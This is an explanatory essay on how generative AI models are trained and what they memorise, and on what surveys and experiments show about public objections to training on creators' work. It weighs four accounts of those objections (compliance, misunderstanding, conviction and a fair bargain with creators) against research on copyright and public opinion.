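# How the public judges machine learning, and what its judgments mean for AI's legitimacy

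## How AI models are trained, and how public judgment of them is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or code on request. The best-known kind is chatbots such as ChatGPT, and another is image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Developers train these systems by using many examples to adjust a model's numerical settings until its outputs improve. The examples, called training data, are mostly works that people made, such as books, news articles, photographs and songs. Developers used many of these works without asking the people who made them.

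Most people have never studied how machine learning works, but they still hold firm views on whether a machine can be creative, who deserves credit or blame for its output, and whether developers wrong writers or painters by training on their work. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have measured these views with surveys and experiments, while courts decide some of the same questions under their own rules. People disagree about how much weight the public's views deserve. A developer could treat them as a misunderstanding that a better explanation would correct, or as a sign that the company lacks a permission it needs. Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of the technology and of what surveys can show, as well as a few distinctions about legitimacy.

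### Training, step by step

Training begins with copying. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), developers download web pages with automated tools, license some material from publishers, and reuse data from their own customers. Some have also taken books from pirate collections. One dataset, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised source. The makers of Stable Diffusion told the Office that they had trained it on a filtered set of two billion captioned images. After collecting the data, developers remove material such as error messages and mislabelled pictures, strip out leftover web page text like "next" buttons, and merge what remains. They make further copies because they have to move the files between storage systems and convert them to other formats.

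The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. At the start these numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The U.S. Copyright Office explains the adjustment with a toy model that predicts a firm's sales from its advertising budget. The first guess might be sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. A program measures the guess's error against past records and changes the two numbers to reduce it, arriving at, say, sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. A language model is trained by the same kind of procedure, but it has billions of numbers and predicts the next piece of a text.

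Engineers call these pieces tokens, and each is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each passage in the training data, the model predicts every token from the ones before it. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this with many batches of passages. Many image generators use a variant of this method. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture, and the model predicts the noise so that software can subtract it. After enough training, the model can turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture.

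Researchers tested the predictions of Meta's Llama 3 model on a famous nonsense sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The U.S. Copyright Office reports that after "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and each later word got more than 90%. The chance of getting the whole sentence from its first word is therefore at least 14% (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is very high for a nonsense sentence, presumably because people quote it a lot. To write something, a chatbot picks one of the probable tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and predicts again.

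A model at this stage continues text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two common methods. In one, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people indicate which outputs they prefer and the developer adjusts the model to make that sort of output more likely. Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so no one can simply remove the fine-tuning and leave a neutral model. Arguments about a chatbot's manners or politics are therefore partly about how it was trained. Newer "reasoning" systems also generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer, according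 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

### What a trained model keeps

Training produces a set of weights, not a folder of works for the model to look things up in. Lin describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training data, meaning one that discards detail, and most outputs as recombinations of patterns from many sources. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image collection it was trained on takes up about 80,000. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold roughly 675 megabytes. As they trained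 their models on more data, memorisation rose until the capacity was full, then fell as the models began to generalise.

The compression is uneven, though, and the model keeps some passages almost word for word. Researchers say that a model has memorised a passage when its weights encode the passage in some form. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this from extraction, in which the model reproduces the passage in its output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Extraction is still the usual evidence for memorisation, provided the match is long enough to rule out coincidence. The customary minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper objects to a recent study that counted matches of only five words, since a phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily appear by chance.

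Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by the stricter standard in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, testing 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of 0.1% or more as a success. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so this threshold is stricter than it sounds.

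Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta lets people download, had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost entirely. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced nearly the whole book. So a person who thinks of a model as a giant copying machine is right about only a few books, but a company that describes its model as nothing but statistics is wrong about those few. Surveys have examined what people believe about this.

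### Copyright and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to copy, distribute and adapt it. It protects the particular words or images, but not ideas or general styles. Since training involves copying, a developer who uses protected works needs either permission or a legal exception. In the United States, the main exception that might apply is fair use, which allows some copying of protected works without permission. The U.S. Copyright Office lists four factors that a court must consider: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it the defendant took; and the effect on the market for the original. Judges weigh these case by case, and the party claiming fair use has to prove it.

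As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI firms may train on copyrighted work, as Williams reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A final ruling would not settle the moral question, because someone can think a use is lawful and still think it shabby. None of the four fair use factors directly covers whether the developer credited the artist or asked first.

### Folk intuition, legitimacy and tolerance

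A folk intuition is a judgment people reach quickly, without specialist knowledge or explicit argument. For example, someone might hear that a company trained a model on a dead singer's recordings and immediately think this is wrong. Lin uses a related term, "folk theory", for an informal explanation of how a technology works, such as the idea that a chatbot is just autocomplete. A folk theory can influence a folk intuition. If you believe the model stores every recording, the training may look more like theft. Lin uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining things, not as an insult, and finds it among researchers and policymakers as well as ordinary users.

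Suppose a researcher finds that an intuition is common. What follows for developers depends on which of several things one wants to know:

- Public legitimacy is the degree to which people in fact accept that AI developers are entitled to act as they do.
- Normative legitimacy is whether developers really are entitled to act so, whatever people think.
- Tolerance is putting up with a practice, or using its products, without approving of it.

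A hypothetical firm trains an image generator on holiday photographs that people posted publicly. In a poll, 65% of adults say the firm had no right to do this, so its public legitimacy is low. Most of those adults use the generator every week because it is free and their friends use it, so tolerance is high. Neither the poll nor the usage establishes whether the firm had the right. If the best moral argument were that posting a picture publicly leaves others free to train on it, the firm would have normative legitimacy despite its low public legitimacy. If the firm cited its millions of weekly users as proof of public support, it would be presenting tolerance as approval.

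Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, appeal to democratic theories on which the law should reflect laypeople's intuitions, partly because this motivates citizens to comply. On such a view, a law's normative legitimacy partly depends on its public legitimacy. It is less clear that the argument applies to a private company's decisions.

### Polls, vignettes and labels

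Researchers measure these attitudes mainly in three ways, one of which is polling. In a poll, they ask a sample of people the same questions, and the results can show how common a view is if the sample resembles the population. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents and an even split, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Polls are less useful for finding out why people hold a view, and their results are sensitive to wording. More people could well say yes when asked whether AI companies may "learn from" artists' work than when asked whether they may "copy" it, though both verbs describe something that happens in training.

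A vignette experiment is better suited to finding causes. Randomly assigned groups judge short stories that differ in one detail. Half the participants might read about a student who had a chatbot polish an essay, and half about a student who had a friend do it. Because the groups were assigned at random, a reliable difference in how harshly they judge the student must come from the change of helper. The result is weak evidence of what share of the country would blame the student, and it may not hold for a different story, such as one about a surgeon.

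In a label experiment, participants judge the same poem or picture, but the researcher tells some of them that a person made it and others that an AI did. Any gap in the ratings comes from what people believe about the work's origin. The design can't show whether AI poems are any good, or whether readers could spot one without the label. If participants see both labels, they can guess what the study is about and may exaggerate the contrast, or suppress it to seem fair. Showing each person only one label avoids this but takes more participants.

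### How to read an effect size

Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" when a gap as large as the one observed would seldom arise by chance if the story or label made no difference. With enough participants, even a trivial gap will pass this test. Researchers often measure the size of a gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings typically spread around the average.

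Take an invented label experiment with 200 people, 100 in each group, who rate a poem from 1 to 7. Those who think a person wrote it give it 5.0 on average, and those who think an AI wrote it give it 4.4. The standard deviation is 1.2 in both groups. Then

d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.2 = 0.5.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but these are rough conventions. If the ratings follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, a d of 0.5 means that the person who saw the "human" label gives the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The label affects ratings, but the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. If ratings had varied more, with a standard deviation of 3 on a longer scale, the same gap of 0.6 points would have given a d of only 0.2.

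The estimate is also uncertain. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.5 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, or from a small effect to a large one. One experiment of this size can show that a label effect probably exists, but not how strong it is.

### Online panels and hypothetical stories

Many of these studies recruit people through websites that pay volunteers small sums to answer questions. These panels are quick and cheap, but their members chose to sign up, and they tend to be younger and more used to the internet than the general population. Researchers can give more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. This helps correct for age or education, but much less for familiarity with AI, because there are no census figures for it. Some panel members may also use a chatbot to answer the questions. Random assignment makes comparisons between groups fairly robust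 to these problems, so a panel can show that a label lowers ratings more reliably than it can show that 60% of a country objects to something.

Hypothetical stories raise another worry, because participants have nothing at stake when they answer. Lima and colleagues partly addressed this by holding a real competition for AI-generated art, with 432 participants and cash prizes for the ten best submissions. Some participants made images with a generator, some only judged other people's, and some did both. When participants decided who should get the prizes, they judged their own images much more favourably than those of others. When the same study asked who should hold hypothetical rights over the images, they did not favour themselves. Real stakes may bring out a self-interest that surveys miss, but the difference could also arise because one question was about how good a picture was and the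 other was about who should own it.

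## Four views of what public judgments about AI are worth

Suppose pollsters find that most adults think developers should ask permission before training a model on an artist's work. People who trust the poll can still disagree about what a legislature or an AI company should do. Their answers tend to depend on where they think the objection comes from. There are at least four accounts of that:

- On the compliance view, the objections express shared moral judgments, and law and development should follow them because people obey and cooperate with rules that match their sense of right.
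- On the misunderstanding view, the objections come from a false picture of machine learning and would soften if people had a true one.
- On the conviction view, the objections are moral reflexes or fixed convictions, and facts do little to move them.
- On the bargain view, people object to the terms. Nobody asked the creators or paid them, and a few companies gained power from their work. A fair deal would settle the quarrel.

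These views can overlap, and one person may object for several reasons. But the choice between them affects what a company does. A company that accepts the misunderstanding view will publish explainers, while one that accepts the bargain view will have to pay people.

### Cooperation with rules that seem right

The compliance view is behind the democratic theories of law that Lima and colleagues draw from the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. To link legitimacy with obedience, they cite *Popular legitimacy and the exercise of legal authority* (Tyler and Jackson, 2014), which reports that legitimacy plays an important part in getting people to comply with the law. Researchers in this field usually measure legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey, plus trust and confidence in institutions, which makes it a kind of public legitimacy rather than normative legitimacy.

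Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, make a fuller case, though their subject is criminal law. They distinguish "legitimacy" from "moral credibility", which other scholars often treat as the same thing. Legitimacy, in their sense, comes from fair procedure, such as neutral judges, a chance to speak and a way to correct errors. A defendant can lose her case and still think the court treated her fairly. Moral credibility comes from results, and a legal system has it when people think that courts generally punish those who deserve it, and by about the right amount.

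Bowers and Robinson describe several ways in which moral credibility could lead people to obey the law. One is stigma, since a conviction shames someone only if the neighbours believe that courts convict the right people. Another is cooperation. When people think the system is unjust, witnesses keep quiet, jurors disregard their instructions, and a few people turn to vigilantism. Bowers and Robinson put more weight on a less obvious route, through the friends, families and consciences that make most people behave well more than fear of prison does. Criminal law can strengthen those influences only if it has a good record, which also helps in new or unclear cases, where people may defer to a rule without fully seeing the reason for it.

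AI training is a new and unclear case, so the argument applies readily to it. If people come to believe that copyright protects film studios against teenagers who download films but doesn't protect illustrators against AI companies, they have less reason to feel bad about the downloading. A court ruling against an AI company will also do less damage to the company's reputation if the public has stopped taking copyright seriously.

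Lima and colleagues add that copyright, which is meant to encourage people to create by promising them control and income, can only encourage those who know about that promise and believe it. An illustrator who thinks anything she posts will end up in a training set may stop posting, whatever the courts have decided. Even when lawmakers have good reasons to depart from public opinion, Lima and colleagues think knowing it helps them limit the backlash.

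The argument is weaker for AI than for criminal law, though. Criminal law applies to the whole public, while rules about training apply mostly to a small number of companies, which may care more about fines than about what an average citizen finds fair. The difference is smaller if cooperation counts as well as obedience, since developers rely on millions of people to post new material and on publishers to give their software access. Someone who holds the compliance view can compare publishers who now block that software to the witness who keeps quiet.

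The argument also applies only to judgments that people share. If half the public thinks training is theft and half thinks it is like reading in a library, no rule will match everyone's sense of right. Fair procedure may then do more good than any particular result. A legislature could hold open hearings, listen to illustrators, and still allow training, and some illustrators might accept the outcome because they got a fair hearing. Bowers and Robinson think a legal system should usually pursue both fair procedure and credible results, but should put credible results first in the uncommon cases where it can have only one.

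The most serious problem is that an opinion can be widespread and wrong, as Bowers and Robinson concede. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. The state laws that banned it matched that opinion well, but they were unjust. So the compliance argument gives lawmakers a practical reason to find out what people think, and some reason to follow it, but it doesn't show that the public is right.

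Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its power over them, so their attitudes have more moral importance than most theorists have thought. Political philosophers usually treat public support for a state as separate from its right to rule. Song's argument is promising for the compliance view, but it is hard to extend to training. A stranger who wants to borrow your car needs your permission even if all your neighbours approve. Similarly, a large majority in favour of training would not obviously license a company to use the work of an illustrator who refuses.

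### A false picture of the machine

On the misunderstanding view, many people who say that an image generator steals may picture software that cuts pieces out of stored pictures and glues them together. Their objection then rests on a factual claim that is false for most pictures. Stable Diffusion has 4 gigabytes of weights and was trained on two billion images, which comes to two bytes per image, less than a single uncompressed colour pixel usually takes. A person who learns this might reasonably stop saying that the generator steals.

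The view has some historical support. In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles", in which people first see a new technology as a threat to social norms and later come to accept it. Early portable cameras went through this cycle, as did drones and wearable devices more recently. Bracanović suggests that some of today's worries about AI may also subside as people become more familiar with the technology and understand it better.

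However, people can become familiar with a technology without understanding it, as they got used to cameras without studying optics. Part of the worry about cameras may have faded because societies addressed it with laws and manners about where one may take a picture. Some of the people who stopped complaining may have given up, and their tolerance would be poor evidence that they had been confused.

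Also, correcting a false belief changes an objection only if the objection depends on that belief. Imagine two photographers who both say developers stole from them. One thinks the model keeps her pictures in a folder. The other knows it doesn't, but thinks the company should have asked before copying her pictures. An accurate explanation of model weights may satisfy the first photographer, but it won't change the second's objection because she already knows how they work.

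An accurate lesson would also teach that developers copy works to train on them, that some took books from pirate collections, and that Llama 3.1 70B memorised a few famous books almost entirely. A person who began with a vague idea that the computer "just knows things" might object more after hearing this. In their own study, Lima and colleagues told participants that models learn from a "dataset of human-created content", and participants gave a good deal of credit to the people whose work was in the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that this wording may have influenced the result, but they also point out that an explanation of generative AI is incomplete if it leaves out the training data.

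The misunderstanding view is therefore more convincing when applied to particular objections than to all of them. A researcher can ask what an objector believes about storage or copying, correct any mistakes, and see whether the person still objects. This only works if the explanation is fair. If people stop objecting because a company teaches them that its model "learns just as a student does", they may have replaced one questionable belief with another, since that comparison is also disputed.

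### Reflexes and convictions

The conviction view has an evolutionary form and a psychological form. The evolutionary form is a debunking argument, which explains a belief by a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. If only a horoscope's recommendation led Sam to believe that a medicine works, the belief may still be correct, but Sam's confidence is not evidence that it is.

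Bracanović offers an explanation of this kind for alarm about AI, which he traces to "Stone-Age" moral psychology. He argues that AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems, partly because of three mental mechanisms that evolved under very different conditions. If the argument works, it should also apply to laypeople, since these mechanisms are supposed to be part of human nature.

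One mechanism detects agents, meaning beings with minds and intentions, and it errs on the side of seeing them where there are none. The reason is that the two possible mistakes had very unequal costs. Suppose that failing to notice a predator costs an animal 100 units of fitness, and fleeing from a harmless rustle costs 1. If the probability of a predator is *p*, ignoring the rustle has an expected cost of 100*p* and fleeing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Fleeing is the better choice whenever

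100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101,

which is just under 1%. An animal that follows this rule will run from a great many harmless rustles and will still do better than its braver relatives. Bracanović thinks that robots and chatbots set off the same mechanism in people, even though, in his view, current AI systems have no intentions, emotions or desires.

A second mechanism makes people alert to cheats and rule-breakers. Missing a cheat did more harm than suspecting an honest partner, so evolution favoured people who were quick to see wrongdoing. Bracanović connects this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments usually begin as fast emotional reactions, which people justify afterwards. In experiments, people often condemn odd acts designed to be harmless, such as breaches of sexual or food taboos, and can't say why. The remaining mechanism makes people pay attention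 to bad news about threats and offenders, and pass it on. Bracanović offers a possible sign of this among scholars. There have been 938 publications on the ethics of self-driving cars since 2010, about 59 a year, compared with about 750 on the ethics of cloning after 1997, about 25 a year.

Training in ethics seems to give little protection against this. Bracanović cites experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who asked philosophers and other people to judge well-known moral puzzles in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' answers too, including those of philosophers with doctorates in ethics. Bracanović adds that ethicists have a career interest in finding new problems, a reason for suspicion that doesn't apply to the public.

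Bracanović acknowledges that no one has studied how prone AI ethicists are to seeing agents that aren't there, and he calls his evidence circumstantial. The publication counts are especially weak evidence, because they could have risen for many other reasons. He also says that many concerns about AI are legitimate and important. This is sensible, because the debunking argument has a modest conclusion even if every step is correct. A mechanism that produces many false alarms makes each alarm weak evidence of danger, but a particular alarm may still be correct, and checking it requires looking at the facts of the case.

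The debunking argument is weaker against complaints about training data. A person who thinks that a chatbot is plotting against her may well be seeing an agent that isn't there. But the complaint that a company took people's work without asking is about a decision that real people made. The mechanism for detecting cheats evolved to notice people who take a benefit and give nothing back, so if that is what happened, the mechanism is working correctly. The argument also applies to favorable attitudes toward AI. Bracanović notes that the tendency to see minds in machines leads some people to become attached to chatbots, so evolved reflexes could produce unwarranted affection for AI as easily as unwarranted fear.

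The psychological form of the conviction view doesn't rely on the evolutionary story. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) describes how attitudes to AI are changing from ordinary preferences to beliefs about good and evil. The essay presents results from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of which she is the first author. In that paper, most of those who opposed an AI application showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they would still object even if the practice proved safe and beneficial.

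In a second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she considers whether that attitude is reasonable. Philosophers call a moral position deontological when it treats some acts as wrong in themselves, whatever their consequences. According to the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who published both essays, Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that a deontological objection to AI could be reasonable. She asks whether the facts about the technology and the psychology of moralising support such an objection in practice.

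Her concession matters because many ordinary objections don't depend on consequences, and nobody finds them strange. Suppose a publisher prints extracts from your diary without permission, and the profits pay for a hospital ward. You can admire the ward and still think the publisher wronged you. More evidence about the ward's patients won't change your mind, and it shouldn't, because your only complaint is that the publisher didn't have your permission.

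So a critic who ignores proof of benefits may still respond to other facts. A better test of fixed conviction is whether anything relevant would change the person's mind. Suppose an illustrator says she objects to image generators because nobody asked the artists. A company then trains one only on pictures whose makers agreed to it, and she objects just as strongly, now saying that the pictures it produces are soulless. Someone who holds the conviction view will say that her first reason was never the real one. That may be true, but she may also have had both reasons from the start and mentioned only one.

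### A fair deal for creators

If many objections are really about permission and payment, the next question is what terms would satisfy people. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) proposes renegotiating those terms. Lisa Macpherson works for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and Anna Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, which provides free licences that let people share their work on stated terms. Their main concern is the "knowledge commons", the information and culture that everyone can use, such as Wikipedia, library collections and much online journalism.

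They think that AI has broken an old bargain. Creators and publishers supplied content to the open web, and in return search engines and social networks credited them and sent them visitors. A recipe site, for instance, let Google copy its pages because Google sent it readers. A chatbot that provides the recipe directly sends far fewer. Macpherson and Tumadóttir report that publishers now receive far fewer visitors than they used to for each visit by a web crawler, the software that collects pages.

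Technology firms and content owners have both responded by restricting access to material that used to be open. Macpherson and Tumadóttir call it "extractive enclosure" when technology firms treat other people's work as free raw material and keep the benefits to themselves. Some firms sign exclusive licences, and some ignore a site's instructions or disguise their crawlers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of web scrapes violated robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. They call it "defensive enclosure" when publishers and other owners react by blocking crawlers, suing, or demanding licences. Owners are also most likely to hold back their most valuable material. Researchers and ordinary readers, who had no part in the dispute, then lose access too.

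On this account, a person who says that AI companies steal is complaining about an exchange in which one side has stopped giving anything back. Better terms might answer her complaint, but an explanation of how weights work or a list of medical breakthroughs won't. Tumadóttir (2026), in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, says such terms should provide a real say for people who share their work, protection for uses in the public interest, and something in return from those who benefit.

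Tumadóttir thinks the obvious alternative, strengthening copyright so that developers always need permission, uses the wrong tool. Her example is from 2019, when a news story revealed that IBM had built a dataset largely from openly licensed Flickr photographs and that it was being used to train facial recognition. Copyright was not designed to protect privacy or control surveillance. Creative Commons licences also operate through copyright, so where the law already makes an exception for training, a licence's conditions may have no effect. Creative Commons opposes expanding copyright because it thinks ideas and facts should remain free for everyone. In *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, Public Knowledge looks for policies that would keep fair use while preserving publishers' reasons to produce news.

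Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, supports Macpherson and Tumadóttir's project but finds it incomplete. He reports that they regard training as fair use, want to protect scraping by researchers and journalists, and hope to change the economics of the web so that publishers have less reason to close their sites. He asks what this would mean in practice, and who apart from the public has an interest in it. Blocking scrapers is rational for a publisher that fears for its survival, and Werdmuller expects it to continue until someone offers a concrete alternative.

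Bargaining power is part of the difficulty. If training is fair use, a developer that can reach a page doesn't need the owner's permission to train on it. The owner's leverage then comes mainly from being able to block the crawler, and the new bargain is meant to make blocking unnecessary. Macpherson and Tumadóttir recognise that developers may not negotiate willingly, and say that policymakers may have to give them incentives or impose requirements.

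In a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Downes (2026) rejects the premise that there was ever a bargain. He argues that most people who post online are just talking to each other, and that only those who always meant to charge for access will respond by closing it. He expects the new bargain to favour institutions and burden ordinary people with legal language.

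He might be right about who would gain, as a hypothetical example shows. If developers paid $100 million into a fund and divided it equally among the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion, each image would earn five cents. A picture agency with ten million images would receive $500,000, and a person with 200 holiday photographs would receive $10. The agency could afford a lawyer to negotiate better terms, while the photographer might not think $10 is worth filling in a form. Paying people according to how much their images influenced the output, instead of how many were used, might be fairer, but Lima and colleagues note that calculating each example's contribution to a given output can be computationally intractable.

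Downes's point about history is a weaker objection. If there was no bargain, AI companies didn't break one, but a company can wrong people who never made a deal with it. Someone who posted pictures for her friends may have had no business model, but she could still have had a reasonable expectation about who would use the pictures.

A deal with creators would also not satisfy people whose objection isn't about money, such as those who dislike the idea of an AI-written eulogy at a funeral. Support for paying creators may also be weaker than it looks in surveys. Lima and colleagues' participants were happy to recognise the artists behind the training data as authors, but doing so cost them nothing. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would have shared their own prize money.

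### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different predictions about what would change people's minds. The writers above don't state a prediction for every case, but their arguments suggest the following.

| View | People learn how training works | Creators agree and developers pay them | Researchers prove large benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Most objections remain, because they express shared principles | Objections fall if the shared principle is to ask and pay, and cooperation rises | Little change while the practice still seems unfair |
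| Misunderstanding | Objections fall sharply | Little further change among people who already understand training | Little change, except among people who thought the technology was useless |
| Conviction | Little change | Little change, and objectors give new reasons | Little change |
| Bargain | Little change, or more objections as people learn whose work developers used | Objections fall sharply, especially among creators | Little change unless creators share in the benefits |

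The last column is the least useful for choosing between the views, because all four predict, for different reasons, that many objectors will keep objecting even when shown proof of benefits. Consequence insensitivity alone is therefore weak evidence for the conviction view, even though that view's supporters cite this finding most readily.

Teaching people how AI models are trained would test the misunderstanding view more clearly. Researchers would need to check whether participants learned something, perhaps with a short quiz before and after the lesson, and whether objections fell most among those whose beliefs changed. If objections fell just as much among people who learned nothing, the lesson's friendly tone might explain the drop.

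An experiment can best distinguish the bargain view from the conviction view by varying consent and payment. It should vary them separately, since an artist might care about one and not the other. A vignette experiment could use four versions of a story about an image generator: the company neither asks artists nor pays them, asks but doesn't pay, pays without asking, or does both. If objections hardly differ between the versions, that would be evidence against the bargain view. If objections fall only when the company asks, a fund that pays people automatically would not reduce them.

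The compliance view is harder to test with stories because it is mainly about behaviour. Researchers would need to check whether people post less, block more crawlers or break copyright rules more often after lawmakers adopt a policy the public considers unfair. Continued use of chatbots wouldn't settle the question, because people may use a product they disapprove of.

The conviction view also needs tests over a longer period, because its two forms have different implications for whether objections last. An evolved alarm at something unfamiliar may fade as people get used to AI, as the alarm about cameras did, while a settled moral conviction could last for years. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly to tell the difference.

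In all of these studies, an average can hide differences between people. Suppose 100 people object to training, and after a lesson their average objection falls from 6 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Everyone may have dropped by one point, or 20 people who had thought the model stored stolen pictures may have dropped from 6 to 1 while the other 80 didn't change. In the second case, the misunderstanding view is right about a fifth of the objectors, and the other 80 people's objections need another explanation.

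## What people think happens inside a chatbot

The misunderstanding view assumes that many people object to AI because they misunderstand how it works. Surveys show that many people do misunderstand it, but hardly anyone has tested whether this causes their objections.

### Databases, scripts and word prediction

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. They weighted the answers to match the population, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. They published the full data, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to examine what people know about AI.

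In the survey, 86% of people said that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer knew how it does this. When asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that the system guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. If people had chosen at random among the four options, about 25% would have picked that answer.

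Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. This isn't very surprising, because using a chatbot feels much like using a search engine. You type a question and an answer appears. Young people in India and the United States made this comparison in interviews for *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024). They imagined the software scanning a database of the internet and returning the top result, which they trusted because they were used to trusting search engines.

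A later survey also suggests that people learn little about AI from using it. For Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026 whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what random guessing would produce if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only options. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

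Still, the people who chose the database are less wrong than they look, because many chatbots now search the web or a collection of files before answering and pass what they find to the model along with the question. Someone who has watched a chatbot list its web sources has a decent reason to say that it looks things up. Lin also counts "just next-token prediction" as a misconception, because it describes how developers train a model better than what the finished product can do. The answer the pollsters counted as correct was the best of the four, but incomplete.

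Another question in the Searchlight survey is more relevant to whether training is wrong. When the pollsters asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents gave the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer resembles one kind of fine-tuning but leaves out most of the training.

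A third of the public wrongly believed that a chatbot follows rules written by programmers. If that were true, novelists would have nothing to complain about, so the belief makes training look more innocent than it is.

### Metaphors for AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." in their own words, since a list of answers can suggest ideas that people would never have come up with themselves. The study recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and told them that accuracy didn't matter. Removing unusable answers, including 276 that were suspiciously similar to ChatGPT's, left 11,790 metaphors.

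To sort the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "a hammer" and "a Swiss Army knife" end up close together. A second program grouped neighbouring metaphors into 50 clusters. The researchers read the clusters and merged those with similar themes, which left 20. About a fifth of the metaphors didn't fit any cluster at first, and the researchers added each of these to one of the 20 if it was close enough to that cluster's average.

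The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Another 5% compared AI to a library or encyclopedia. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for anthropomorphism, meaning how far it attributes human qualities to AI. They hid the word "AI" from a language model and compared the probabilities that it gave to different pronouns in the gap:

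score = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

Suppose the model gives "he" or "she" a probability of 60% in "___ is a teacher" and gives "it" 10%. The ratio is 6, so its logarithm is positive and the metaphor counts as human-like. For "___ is a calculator", "it" would be more likely and the score would be negative. To measure warmth, the researchers calculated whether a metaphor's numbers were closer to those of words that earlier studies had rated as warm or to those of words rated as cold. They measured competence the same way.

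Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The direction of these trends is more informative than their size, especially for warmth, because the scale runs from −1 to 1 and its zero point means little. Scores for single answers are also rough. In the researchers' own examples, "Shoddy thief" counts as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" counts as cold. Such errors partly cancel out across 1,000 answers a month, but they matter more in a group of 57.

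Even so, "thief" predicted low trust in AI and reluctance to use it, and still did after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race, how often people used AI, and how warm, competent and human-like their metaphors were. This is likely because "thief" is an accusation, while most of the other metaphors describe what AI does. One participant wrote that AI "uses others writings, drawings, and creativity" and passes the result off as original, and added that people had created it to steal jobs. Someone who already believes AI does wrong is unlikely to trust it. But she may also have distrusted AI first and chosen the metaphor to match, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show which came first.

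The participant's complaint about writings and drawings doesn't depend on a mistake about how AI works, either.

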